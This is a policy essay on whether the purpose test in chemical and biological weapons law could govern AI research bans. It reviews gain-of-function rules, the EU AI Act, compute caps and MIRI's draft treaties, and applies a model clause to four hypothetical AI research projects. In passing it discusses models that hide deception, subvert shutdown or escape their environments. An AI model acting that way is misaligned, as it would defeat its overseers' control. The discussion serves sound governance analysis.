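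The policing exception probably makes it easier for armies to violate the ban on using tear gas in war. Governments may lawfully make thousands of tear gas grenades for police, so an army can get them without building a secret factory.

### Three secret projects

On 4 September 2001, six weeks after the United States rejected the draft verification protocol for biological weapons, *The New York Times* revealed three secret American projects. Government agencies had built, or planned to build, parts of an offensive capability in order to understand what an enemy might do with one.

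The Central Intelligence Agency ran Clear Vision from 1997 to 2000. It feared that a small germ bomb of Soviet design might be for sale abroad, so its contractor built a copy and tested how well it spread its contents. The copy had no fuse, and the tests used harmless material. In Bacchus, a Pentagon agency built a small germ factory in the Nevada desert from equipment anyone could buy, to see whether terrorists could do the same without attracting attention. The factory made a harmless bacterium related to anthrax. Jefferson was still a plan when the newspaper disclosed it. Russian scientists had published work on a genetically altered strain of anthrax, and the United States had asked for a sample but not received one. The Defense Intelligence Agency therefore proposed to recreate the strain and check whether the American vaccine worked against it.

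Officials said that all three were defensive and therefore legal. This is fairly easy to accept for Bacchus, because the factory was built from ordinary commercial equipment and made no dangerous agent. The convention's text also gives good support for Jefferson, since testing a vaccine against an existing strain is among the most protective kinds of research and would have needed only a small amount of the strain.

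Clear Vision is harder to defend, and government lawyers disagreed about it at the time. Article I's separate clause on weapons and equipment has no exception for protective purposes, and whether it covers an object depends on what the object is "designed" to do. The CIA's defenders could answer that its engineers designed the copy for a test, not for hostile use. The copy also couldn't have worked as a bomb. Critics could reply that a bomblet is designed for armed conflict whoever builds it, and that a copy keeps the purpose of the original design.

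The critics seem to have the stronger argument. If the builder's motive determined what an object was designed for, a state could keep a complete arsenal for "testing", and the clause would add nothing to the one on agents. The missing fuse matters more than the motive because an inspector could check whether the object has a fuse.

A broader objection to research of this kind is that a scientist can imagine almost any weapon, so if imagining a threat justifies building it in order to study it, the protective purpose has no limit. James Leonard, who had led the American delegation that negotiated the convention, made a related complaint with Milton Leitenberg and Richard Spertzel in *Biodefense crossing the line*. They feared that new American laboratories for studying biological threats would do work that other countries could not distinguish from a weapons programme. Those countries might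 then start similar work, also in the name of defence.

Supporters of threat research make the serious counterargument that the Soviet programme had shown an enemy could develop weapons nobody expected. A vaccine that fails against a real strain gives soldiers false confidence, and intelligence reports can't settle whether a vaccine works. One reasonable compromise would let a laboratory recreate a threat that somebody already possesses, as in Jefferson, but not invent a new one. Applying that rule would still depend on secret intelligence about what other countries have.

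The secrecy did at least as much damage as the research. The United States had left these projects out of its annual reports to other members, and former officials said that even the Clinton White House had not known about all of them. American officials would probably have treated a hidden germ factory in Iran as strong evidence of a violation, however Iran explained it.

### How a government reviews its own defence work

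American agencies now try to settle such questions before the work starts. At the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security, the people running a project describe it to a treaty compliance office. Specialists there check whether the agent, the amount and the planned work fit the project's stated protective purpose. Most proposals involve a vaccine, a detector or a mask and raise no difficulty. Doubtful ones go to a group of senior officials and lawyers, who can approve a project, change it or stop it. If the scientists later want to change the work, the project needs another review.

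Reviewers can apply the types-and-quantities test with better information than any inspector would have. They can read the classified plans, ask why a gram is necessary when a milligram might do, and suggest a harmless substitute. They can also do this early, before buildings and careers depend on the programme.

But the reviewers work for the government whose conduct they judge, and often for the same department. They hear from colleagues who believe in the project, and no foreign scientist is present to point out how the work would look from Moscow or Tehran. They may also share their colleagues' view of the threat, which makes the protective purpose seem convincing. Even an honest review persuades mainly the government that conducted it, since Soviet officials could also have produced documents certifying that Biopreparat was defensive.

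A few countries have let outsiders see some of this work. In 2016, for example, Germany invited foreign experts to its army's microbiology institute in Munich. Such visits are voluntary, and the host decides what to show, but they give other governments some evidence beyond a declaration.

### The bird flu dispute

The case that did most to change the rules for research involved no deception. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it hardly ever spread between people. The researchers wanted to learn whether it could evolve to spread that way, and which changes in wild viruses should worry health officials.

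The biological convention did not prohibit this flu research. The work was peaceful, governments funded it openly, and a few vials of virus are a normal amount for a flu laboratory. But the virus might have caused a pandemic if it had infected a technician.

The early argument was mostly about publication, because officials feared that someone hostile might copy the work. In December 2011 an American advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details. In January flu researchers announced a pause in the work, which lasted a year. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised manuscripts and voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's and twelve to six to support publishing Fouchier's. Both papers appeared within months.

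The Netherlands tried to apply a purpose clause. European export rules require a licence to send some sensitive technology abroad but exempt "basic scientific research". Fouchier argued that his paper was exempt and applied for a licence only under protest. A Dutch court sided with the government in 2013, partly because the work had a practical goal. An appeal court set that judgment aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, which left the meaning of the exemption unsettled. Whether research is basic or applied also has little to do with how dangerous it is.

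### Judging research by what it might cause

An effects test judges research by what it is likely to bring about, whatever its purpose. The idea predates the flu dispute. In 2004 a committee of the US National Research Council, chaired by the biologist Gerald Fink, listed seven kinds of experiment that deserved a review before they started. It defined them by their results, such as making a germ spread more easily or making a vaccine useless, regardless of the researchers' motives.

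The US government adopted a version of this in March 2012. Its policy covered work that used any of fifteen agents and could be expected to produce one of seven results. Officials had to look for research whose products or knowledge someone could directly misapply to cause serious harm. The policy thus judged research by its effects, but mainly by whether somebody else could misuse it.

Accidents became the larger worry in 2014. That summer, dozens of workers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to live anthrax, and a government scientist found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom near Washington. In October the White House stopped new federal funding for research that might reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. The pause affected 21 projects. The National Institutes of Health (NIH),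 the main American funder of medical research, later let ten of them continue.

The scientists who argued over the pause were trying to estimate the same risk and got wildly different answers. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby calculated in 2014 that a year of such work in one laboratory might have between a one in ten thousand and a one in a thousand chance of starting a pandemic. They put the possible deaths between 2 million and 1.4 billion. At the higher probability, the expected toll is:

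> 0.001 × 2 million = 2,000 deaths per laboratory per year

> 0.001 × 1.4 billion = 1.4 million deaths per laboratory per year

Fouchier replied with an estimate based on the precautions in his own laboratory, which implied an expected wait of longer than the age of the universe for an infection there. Lipsitch and Inglesby had relied on accident rates from laboratories that may have been less careful, while Fouchier multiplied together the risk reductions from safeguards that could fail at the same time. The true risk is presumably somewhere between the two estimates, but that range gives a regulator very little guidance.

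A new policy replaced the pause in December 2017. A panel at the health department would review proposals that were expected to create a more dangerous version of a potential pandemic germ. It would ask whether the benefits justified the risk and whether a safer experiment could answer the same question. The policy exempted surveillance and vaccine development, so a test based on effects now included an exception based on purpose. The panel reviewed only three projects in its first five years, mainly because the funding agency decided which proposals to send it.

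Under a test of what researchers can reasonably expect, an unexpected result is not a violation, even if it is harmful. One project that did not go through that review was NIH-supported work on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan, China. NIH staff had judged that the experiments were not expected to make the viruses more dangerous to people. In 2021 NIH disclosed that mice infected with one altered virus had become sicker than mice infected with the original, and called the result unexpected. NIH also said that the viruses in these experiments were too distantly related to the one that causes COVID-19 to have been its source.

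In May 2024 the Biden administration announced a policy that covered many more agents and combined the rules on misuse with those on germs that could cause a pandemic. Scientists would assess their own projects first, and their institutions and funders would check the assessments. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025.

### The American rules in 2026

President Trump signed an order on 5 May 2025, the day before that date, telling agencies to suspend "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes a germ more harmful or contagious and could have serious consequences for society. He also gave his staff 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy, but they took more than a year.

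The replacement came on 28 July 2026. *NIH Announces Policy to Prohibit Gain-of-Function Research* (Salgado, 2026) reports that NIH director Jay Bhattacharya called it the federal government's first "explicit prohibition" on such research. The policy seems to apply to all pathogens, whereas earlier rules covered only those on a list or those that might cause a pandemic. Before applying for funding, researchers must identify any work that could seriously harm people or farming and weigh its risks and benefits. An independent board, rather than the funding agency, will assess potentially dangerous projects. Violators can lose their federal funding and be barred from new life sciences grants for five years.

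The policy also bans federal money for seven categories of experiment. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account, lists among them work that may help a pathogen spread or evade the immune system, the revival of extinct pathogens such as the 1918 flu virus, and research on "mirror life", hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural organisms. Some scientists fear these microbes could threaten all natural life, though others think it is too early for a ban. The prohibitions depend on the kind of experiment and its likely result, not on what the scientist hopes to learn.

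SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reported that even some scientists who had wanted stricter rules disliked the policy's wording. Lipsitch, who had argued for tighter control for more than a decade, thought it could prove too loose or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, said the policy was meant to have a chilling effect on all research into infectious disease.

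Their concern has some basis in what happened after the 2025 order. Agencies suspended 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, and these remain suspended under the new policy. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, but it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so it is an unlikely source of a sudden pandemic. Some of the suspended work was on antibodies and did not directly involve a pathogen. If regulators consider only whether research could make a germ more harmful, and not how much harm is likely, they will restrict a good deal of ordinary medicine.

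The policy gave agencies 120 days to issue detailed guidance, which put the deadline in late November 2026. It covers only federally funded research. The administration wants to extend control to privately funded research, but Congress would have to pass a law. A company using its own money can therefore still do some experiments that a university can't do with a federal grant.

### Two rules for two dangers

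The drafters of the general purpose criterion wanted to stop governments from preparing to poison or infect people. The criterion does separate that from legitimate work, at least on paper, and nothing in this history suggests that it was badly drafted. But it wasn't meant to regulate accidents, and its types-and-quantities test doesn't help with them, because a single vial of a contagious virus can have a legitimate purpose and still start an outbreak.

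An effects test can't simply replace the criterion, though. Someone who tries to make a poison for murder and fails has produced little danger, but a government should still be able to prosecute. A vaccine plant, on the other hand, handles enough live germs to do serious damage, and few people would want to close it for that reason alone. A law meant to deal with both hostile and reckless work needs two separate conditions:

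> Allowed = the work has a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit it, AND its expected harm is acceptable.

The two conditions also need different evidence. An investigator can look for evidence of the researchers' purpose in their records, customers and messages. Expected harm is a forecast, and the researchers' sincerity is no evidence that the forecast is right. If anything, sincere researchers are likely to underestimate the danger of work they believe in, which is a good reason to have someone who neither does the research nor pays for it judge the expected harm.

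The placement of exceptions also matters. An exception for vaccines or defence makes sense under the first condition, because those are permitted purposes. Under the second condition, the same exception can exempt the most dangerous projects from review. The 2017 policy, for example, might have exempted a risky experiment that somebody described as vaccine development. Drafters of an AI ban would face the same choice about where to put an exception for alignment research.

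## Where purpose already appears in AI law and in draft AI bans

People who draft AI bans have mostly avoided deciding where to put a safety exception, because their drafts rarely restrict research according to its purpose. The drafts limit the computing power used for training, list forbidden kinds of research, or ban systems with certain capabilities. Purpose matters much more in ordinary AI regulation, and the European Union has the most developed example.

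### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, regulates many AI systems according to their "intended purpose". It defines this as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", who is usually the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. Unlike the chemical convention, the Act specifies whose intention counts, and it ties that intention to what the provider writes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents, which regulators can read.

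Purpose then determines the provider's duties. Software that estimates how likely a person is to repay a loan counts as high-risk, so its provider has to manage its risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. The Act makes an exception for software that detects financial fraud. A bank could use nearly the same statistical model for both jobs, and only the first use would be high-risk. A customer who gives a low-risk product a high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties.

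Providers have an incentive to describe their purposes narrowly. The Act deals with this partly by making providers of high-risk systems plan for "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Some of its bans also cover effects. For example, it prohibits certain manipulative techniques that have the objective or the effect of distorting people's behaviour in a way that is likely to cause significant harm, so a company can violate the ban even if it meant well.

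The Act broadly exempts research. It does not apply to AI systems or models developed and used for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development". It also exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. These exemptions don't distinguish alignment research from capabilities research, a distinction that was unnecessary because the Act mainly regulates products. A ban on making AI more capable would have to restrict much of the research that the Act exempts.

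The exemption may also cover some automated AI research. According to the Act's preamble, the rules for general-purpose models shouldn't apply to a model that a company uses purely for internal processes, as long as those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A company could argue that its automated researchers fit this description, though a regulator could reply that they are essential to the models the company sells.

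Large language models posed a more basic problem for the purpose test. The European Commission's original proposal of April 2021 assumed that a provider could state what a system was for. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while lawmakers were still negotiating, and people used it to write essays, screen job applicants and develop software. Its maker couldn't reduce these uses to one intended purpose, and a list of every possible use would have been nearly useless to a regulator.

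Lawmakers therefore added separate rules for general-purpose models, which the Act defines by the range of tasks they can perform. Their providers generally have to supply technical documentation, though many open-source models are exempt. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers of models classified this way must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. A provider can contest the classification, and the Commission can apply it to models below the threshold.

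The EU's experience suggests that purpose works fairly well as a legal criterion for finished products with a specific use. It worked badly for the models that an AI ban would mainly target, and lawmakers replaced it with capability and training compute for those models.

### Limits on training compute

Compute has practical advantages over purpose. AI chips are physical objects from a concentrated industry, and before a training run starts, a developer can estimate how much arithmetic it will take. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals made since 2023 and found that most use a compute threshold as a first filter. Proposals for international agreements generally set the threshold lower than national lawmakers have.

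*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is one of the earliest treaty texts. It would ban systems above 10²⁴ operations and regulate those above 10²¹, requiring their developers to show that they follow safeguards. It would also ban human-level AI and superintelligence (AI that outperforms people in most or all domains), regardless of how much computing they used.

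Miotti names the chemical convention as one of the treaty's models. The convention defines chemical weapons as several things "together or separately", and the treaty uses the same phrase to define artificial intelligence. But the convention's definition depends on what the chemicals are for, while the treaty's describes what AI systems are and do. The treaty mentions purpose mainly to make it irrelevant, since its ban on human-level AI applies to development "for civilian or military purposes".

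A company that trained a very large model to study alignment would therefore break this treaty. Miotti would have an international agency do that research instead, studying powerful systems to learn how to control them. The agency could lift the cap once it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. But members would promise only to negotiate in good faith about creating the agency, so the ban could take effect with nobody allowed to do large-scale alignment work.

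Tolga Bilge's draft treaty, which Scholefield and colleagues also review, similarly relies on an institution. Only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory could develop models trained with more than 10²³ operations, and it would also research alignment. Nobody, including the laboratory, could exceed 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations. This resembles the chemical convention's rule that states may make larger amounts of Schedule 1 chemicals only at approved facilities. An inspector would have to find out who was running the computers, which is easier than finding out why. But alignment researchers elsewhere could not train large models, and a single laboratory might pursue the wrong ideas for years.

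Scholefield and colleagues propose a more permissive "conditional" treaty. Developers could train models above a compute threshold if they accepted audits of the model, the company's security and its management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Because compute would determine who needs an audit, an alignment team would presumably go through the same audits as everyone else.

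| Law or proposal | Training compute (operations) | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti's treaty | 10²¹ | Developers must show safeguards |
| Bilge's treaty | 10²³ | Only the joint laboratory may develop models |
| Miotti's treaty | 10²⁴ | Ban |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Extra safety duties |
| Bilge's treaty | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | Ban for everyone |
| President Biden's 2023 order, since revoked | 10²⁶ | Developers report to the government |

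A cap on compute would not stop AI from improving. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that developers would still find better training data and better algorithms. By one estimate, the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three every year. If that continued for five years, a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁴ operations today would need only:

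> 10²⁴ ÷ 3⁵ ≈ 4 × 10²¹ operations

At that point the training run would be about 240 times smaller than the one the cap was designed to stop. A ban could lower its threshold every year, but eventually ordinary computers would be powerful enough to exceed it. The alternative is to restrict the research that makes training more efficient.

### The two MIRI drafts

Two drafts linked to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) restrict research as well as compute. MIRI is an American nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, published the first draft online to accompany their September 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Two months later, members of MIRI's technical governance team produced a revised version in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature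 Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

The book treaty sets its compute limits in *Article IV* and its research limits in *Article VIII*. The November draft keeps the same numbering and the same thresholds but changes much else:

| | Book treaty | November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Training up to 10²² operations | No approval needed | No approval needed |
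| Training from 10²² to 10²⁴ | Developers report in advance; 30 days of silence usually counts as approval | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve |
| Training above 10²⁴ | Banned | Banned |
| Further training of existing models above 10²³ | Banned | Banned |
| Improvements to training methods | Restricted if they improve capabilities or efficiency at all | Restricted if they significantly raise capabilities toward superintelligence or dramatically cut the computing needed |
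| Who classifies research | The Research Controls division of a new agency, the ISIA | The Research Controls division of a Coalition Technical Body |
| Who grants carve-outs from the compute limits | Two-thirds of an executive council | The technical body, subject to an American or Chinese veto |
| Express protection for alignment research | None | None |

Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take roughly a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. The upper limit, 10²⁴, is lower than the training compute of some models already in public use, such as DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

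The book treaty lists five kinds of restricted research. Two concern the manufacture and design of AI chips, and a third concerns training methods that spread the work across many places or run on consumer hardware. The fourth covers any method for creating leading models that improves their capabilities or makes AI cheaper to develop or use. The last is research into AI "paradigms beyond machine learning", which the treaty restricts by subject alone, even if the research produces no advance.

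The division then classifies each restricted activity as Controlled or Banned. Governments monitor Controlled research and make it available for review, so some restricted research can go ahead. The treaty gives no criteria for choosing between the two classes. A sympathetic official could classify an alignment project as Controlled, but a researcher would have no right to that classification.

The November draft is narrower and uses an effects test. It restricts "only research that would materially advance toward ASI", meaning artificial superintelligence, or that would undermine the checks on compliance. The draft also permits and encourages work on specific applications, such as drug discovery, medical diagnosis and robots for particular tasks, as long as it doesn't advance general capabilities. Scher and colleagues hope this will leave most useful AI unaffected.

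The exception for applications covers little alignment research, because alignment researchers usually study the general-purpose models that the ban targets rather than narrow systems such as tumour detectors. Suppose a researcher finds a training method that makes a general-purpose model deceive its users less and, as a side effect, answer questions slightly better. The book treaty would restrict it. The November draft probably wouldn't unless the improvement was significant, and someone would have to predict in advance whether it would be.

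Both drafts allow carve-outs from the compute limits for "safety evaluations", self-driving vehicles and medical technology. An evaluation usually tests an existing model, whereas much alignment work involves changing one. A lenient official could still approve such work under the catch-all for other activities "deemed safe". MIRI's *Summary* of the November draft describes these carve-outs as covering specialised training for "narrow safety or medical purposes", wording that is closer to a purpose clause than the draft's own.

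The November draft includes a whitelist of AI techniques, and training runs above 10²² operations may use no others. A new technique on such a run would be evidence of forbidden research. This gives inspectors something definite to look for, but it is awkward for alignment researchers, who need to test whether new methods still work on larger models. They would have to persuade the technical body to list a method before they could run the experiment that might justify listing it.

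The AI draft does refer to intention in one unusual provision. If a developer exceeds the training limits without permission, the project "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". An unexplained stock of forty tonnes of phosgene would similarly fail the chemical convention's test because of its size, but its owner could answer the charge by identifying a customer. The AI draft doesn't mention any way to rebut its assumption. A laboratory that exceeded the limit without permission to test a safety method would therefore be in the same legal position as one trying to build a superintelligence, and the draft would allow members to use sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military force against either.

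The draft's lack of express protection for alignment research is odd, because lifting its restrictions depends on that research. The restrictions could end when the field has a years-long record of solving alignment problems and experts agree on methods that would work for superintelligence. MIRI describes the pause as a chance for "urgently needed research into the safe design of superhuman minds". The drafters probably assumed that most of this research would fall outside the restricted categories. That may be true of theory and of interpretability work on older models, but experiments that retrain large models would often need permission.

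Scher and colleagues concede that automating alignment research might work if developers were much more careful than they are now, but call relying on it an "irresponsible gamble". They argue that early systems may not be able to solve the problem and that more capable ones might not be trustworthy enough to try. They also suggest that the technical body could check training data for signs that someone is teaching a model to automate AI research. It would be hard to train an automated alignment researcher without the data showing those signs.

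The draft was meant to take effect before such systems existed. It concentrated on training because, in August 2025, its authors did not think AI models were obviously capable enough to speed up the development of superintelligence by doing research themselves. They warned that if this changed, the world would need more invasive controls on running models. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that it has changed.

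American courts could also obstruct the drafts, which would forbid people to publish or teach prohibited research. A federal court ruled in 1996 that computer source code is speech under the First Amendment. *Restricting Dangerous Research* (2025), a history of earlier restrictions on science, concludes that courts would probably stop the government from banning the publication of new algorithms, although the Supreme Court has never decided the question.

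### Bans on what a system can do

Miotti later founded ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. Its 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*, proposes to prevent superintelligence for twenty years. Among other measures, it would prohibit AI systems that improve other AI systems or that can escape the environment their developers put them in. The first prohibition is aimed at recursive self-improvement, but depending on what counts as improvement, it could also stop an agent from retraining another model to be more honest.

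In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's Senate office, called the bill "forthcoming" and linked to a short summary instead of a full text. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause "advanced AI development" until a new federal agency had written safety rules.

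Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence by capability, in either of two ways. A system qualifies if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. It also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the U.S. government. The first definition is very broad, because it covers systems that only equal people. A prosecutor could argue that some current models already meet it.

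People who break the bans could spend up to twenty years in prison, and companies would face what the summary calls the "corporate death penalty". The summary has no exemption for research, but some alignment work would have to continue, because the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as a model's ability to subvert shutdown commands, and somebody would have to work out how to remove them. The final wording could allow that research through a definition of "advanced AI development", a licence from the agency or an express exception.

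A ban on capabilities would target the danger directly. Scher and colleagues would have preferred one, but nobody can confidently predict before training what a model will be able to do. A developer might therefore learn that a system was illegal only after building it. Tests on the finished model can also mislead. A model that answers hard biology questions may not be able to help a novice make a weapon, and a model that does badly in one test may do much better with different instructions.

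### What drafters took from the chemical convention

No published proposal seems to apply the general purpose criterion to AI research by name. Several use the chemical convention as a model, but mostly for its inspections and institutions. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) borrows the convention's combination of supply controls, on-site inspections and joint enforcement. That paper treats chemical weapons as having no legitimate use and only their precursors and factories as dual-use. Chlorine is a counterexample, because it has been used as a weapon and is also used to disinfect water. The criterion was written to deal with such cases, so a reader who overlooks them has little reason to notice it.

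MIRI's November draft follows the Chemical Weapons Convention on challenge inspections, dispute settlement and withdrawal. For the limits on research, however, it cites the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which restricted "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons" unless officials released it. That law classified information by subject, regardless of why a physicist had worked it out.

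*Restricting Dangerous Research* comes closest to adapting the Chemical Weapons Convention to AI research. It first considers three tiers modelled on the convention's schedules: work with few beneficial uses, such as automated cyberattack weapons; dual-use work, such as agents that use software tools; and mainly commercial work, such as personalised advertising. It rejects these tiers because almost all AI research is dual-use. It proposes tiers based on risk instead, partly because regulators would not have to "gauge intent as thoroughly". Research on recursive self-improvement would face stricter rules than research on recommendation systems, whoever did it.

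Debates about cyber weapons have come nearer to the general purpose criterion, because attackers and defenders use much of the same software. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* defines cyber weapons as software "designed and intended" to damage a target's computers or information, and applies the same approach to research aimed at developing such software. A ban based on this definition would allow a security company to write a program that breaks into its own network, but would prohibit a criminal from writing the same program to break into a hospital's.

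Reinhold and Reuter (2021) describe an influential definition of a cyber weapon by Thomas Rid and Peter McBurney that likewise relies on the attacker's intention and choice of target, not technical details. Rid and McBurney recognised that malicious software can have consequences its users never intended. Other specialists have given up on defining the weapon. Computer Weekly's *Is a cyber arms control treaty out of reach* reports an argument for banning certain actions instead, because experts see no chance of verifying what software people possess. Such a ban may be reasonable for cyberattacks, which do their harm when someone carries them out, but it would be less useful against superintelligence if building the system is itself dangerous.

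Purpose has been less prominent in talks on autonomous weapons, where governments have mostly argued about how much control a person must keep over an attack. An older agreement on blinding lasers, however, prohibits those "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness in combat, so it does not cover a laser that blinds someone by accident.

Scher and colleagues considered that wording and found it too weak for AI research, because a researcher might create a superintelligence by accident and nobody knows how far research can go before that becomes likely. This is a strong argument for an effects test on dangerous research, much like the one biologists made after the bird flu experiments, but a weaker argument for leaving purpose out altogether. A ban could judge every experiment by its likely effects and still give alignment researchers a defined route to permission. The MIRI drafts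 leave such permission to the judgement of officials.

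## A purpose clause for AI research, tried on four cases

Drafters could give alignment researchers a defined route to permission by adapting the chemical convention's definition of a weapon. The clause below is only an illustration, written to show how the wording would work:

> "Prohibited research" means research on general-purpose AI systems, and the models, methods and findings it produces, except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this treaty, as long as the methods, scale and retained results are consistent with such purposes.

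> "Purposes not prohibited" means alignment research; protection against harm from AI systems; the use of existing AI systems in medicine, industry, science or teaching; and any other purpose except making general-purpose AI systems able to do more, or to do the same at lower cost.

The clause follows Article II.1(a) closely, but its terms need new meanings:

| Chemical convention | Model clause | Example |
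|---|---|---|
| Agent | A research project and whatever it produces | An experiment, the retrained model and the code |
| Type | Method: what the researchers do, and to which model | Reading a model's internal activity, or retraining it |
| Quantity | Scale, and the results the laboratory keeps | Training compute; saved model files |
| Permitted purpose | Anything except capabilities research | Finding out why a model lies |
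| Schedules | A list of research that laboratories must declare, whether or not it is lawful | Every training run above 10²² operations |

The conventions' limit on quantity needs two equivalents for AI research, one for the size of a project while it runs and one for what it leaves behind. A defence laboratory can use up or destroy a gram of nerve agent, and an AI laboratory can delete a model, but people who have read about a new training method will remember it.

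### Looking inside an open model

Suppose a university group wants to know how an AI model represents the difference between true and false statements. It downloads an open model with 30 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and runs it on a billion tokens, or short pieces of text. This takes about two operations per parameter per token:

> 2 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁹ = 6 × 10¹⁹ operations

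Training a small program to find patterns in the recordings brings the total to about 10²⁰ operations, a hundredth of the lower threshold in the MIRI drafts. A single H100 chip could do this in a day or two.

The project passes both halves of the test. Its purpose is to detect when a model outputs a statement it represents as false, the method leaves the model unchanged, and the scale is ordinary for such work. Someone might later use the published findings to design a better model, but they would need a permitted purpose of their own.

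### A more obedient and more useful model

A company retrains a model with 70 billion parameters on 5 billion tokens of examples in which it follows instructions exactly. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, because the computer also has to work out how to adjust each parameter:

> 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (5 × 10⁹) ≈ 2 × 10²¹ operations

The model now fails to follow part of its instructions in 2% of tasks, down from 8%. It also completes 61% of programming tasks, up from 52%, partly because it follows instructions more reliably. The company's safety team proposed the experiment, and its product division paid half the cost and plans to sell the result.

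The clause permits the safety team's purpose but not the product division's. The intent half doesn't decide the case, because "intended for" doesn't specify how to treat a project with both purposes. The method and scale fit the safety team's purpose. The retained result is a more doubtful fit, because the company keeps a model more capable than the one it started with.

### A stronger model, built to see whether it deceives

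A laboratory suspects that models hide their deception better as they become more capable. To find out, it trains a model with 5 × 10²⁶ operations, ten times the 5 × 10²⁵ used for its best existing model. It plans to test the new model for two months and then delete it, and has no plans to sell anything.

The laboratory passes the intent half of the test if it is sincere. Whether it passes the other half, which requires the scale to fit the purpose, depends on how it describes that purpose. If it wants to learn how deception changes with capability, it could train three smaller models with 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ operations, using about 2% of the compute. But if it wants to know whether a model stronger than any existing one deceives, it has to train a stronger model, and the scale fits the purpose by definition. Biologists who recreate a threat in order to study it can make the same argument.

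A strict reviewer would refuse permission unless the laboratory could show why smaller models wouldn't answer the question. That seems right, since otherwise a laboratory could justify a model of any size by proposing to study models of that size.

### Agents that find cheaper training

A company tells 200 AI agents to find training methods that make a model admit its mistakes. Over two weeks they run 4,000 experiments of about 10¹⁹ operations each, or 4 × 10²² in total. With their best method, the model admits 70% of its mistakes instead of 40%. The method also reaches the model's previous level of general ability with 40% less training compute. The same chips would therefore go 1.67 times as far. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, as the estimate behind the MIRI draft has it, the agents have found nearly six months of progress:

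> log(1.67) ÷ log(3) ≈ 0.47 years

The project satisfies the intent half of the clause when it begins. Each experiment is small, but together they use four times the lower threshold in the MIRI drafts, so the clause would have to specify whether the threshold applies to each experiment or to the total. The main problem is the retained results. The same method makes training cheaper and models more honest, so the company can't delete the first result and keep the second.

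Chemical plants have a similar problem with unwanted by-products. Under Article II.8 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a plant doesn't count as a weapons factory if the chemical in question is an unavoidable by-product of permitted work, as long as it makes up no more than 3% of the plant's total output and the plant is open to inspection. A percentage wouldn't work for AI research, because one idea can matter more than everything else a project produces. The November 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues has a more useful provision, under which governments would set up secure channels for reporting and containing inadvertent discoveries. Under the model clause, the company could report the method and study its effect on honesty under supervision, but not use it to train larger models.

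| Project | Operations | Intent | Methods, scale and retained results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking inside an open model | 10²⁰ | Passes | Pass |
| More obedient, more useful model | 2 × 10²¹ | Unclear | Method and scale pass; keeping the model is doubtful |
| Stronger model, tested for deception | 5 × 10²⁶ | Passes | Fail, unless smaller models can't answer the question |
| Agents that find cheaper training | 4 × 10²² | Passes at the start | Fail if the company freely keeps and uses the method |

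### A prohibited purpose that is not hostile

None of the four projects clearly fails the intent half of the clause, although two produce what the ban is meant to prevent and a third may. In chemistry, the prohibited purpose is poisoning people, which almost every government condemns and a guilty owner tries to hide. AI developers say openly that they want more capable systems, and many expect patients, students and customers to benefit.

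A ban that copied the chemical convention's exemption for "other peaceful purposes" would permit nearly all capabilities research. The model clause avoids this by making greater capability the prohibited purpose. But a purpose clause requires governments to agree first on what to forbid, as they did for gas in the Geneva Protocol, and they have no such agreement about making AI more capable.

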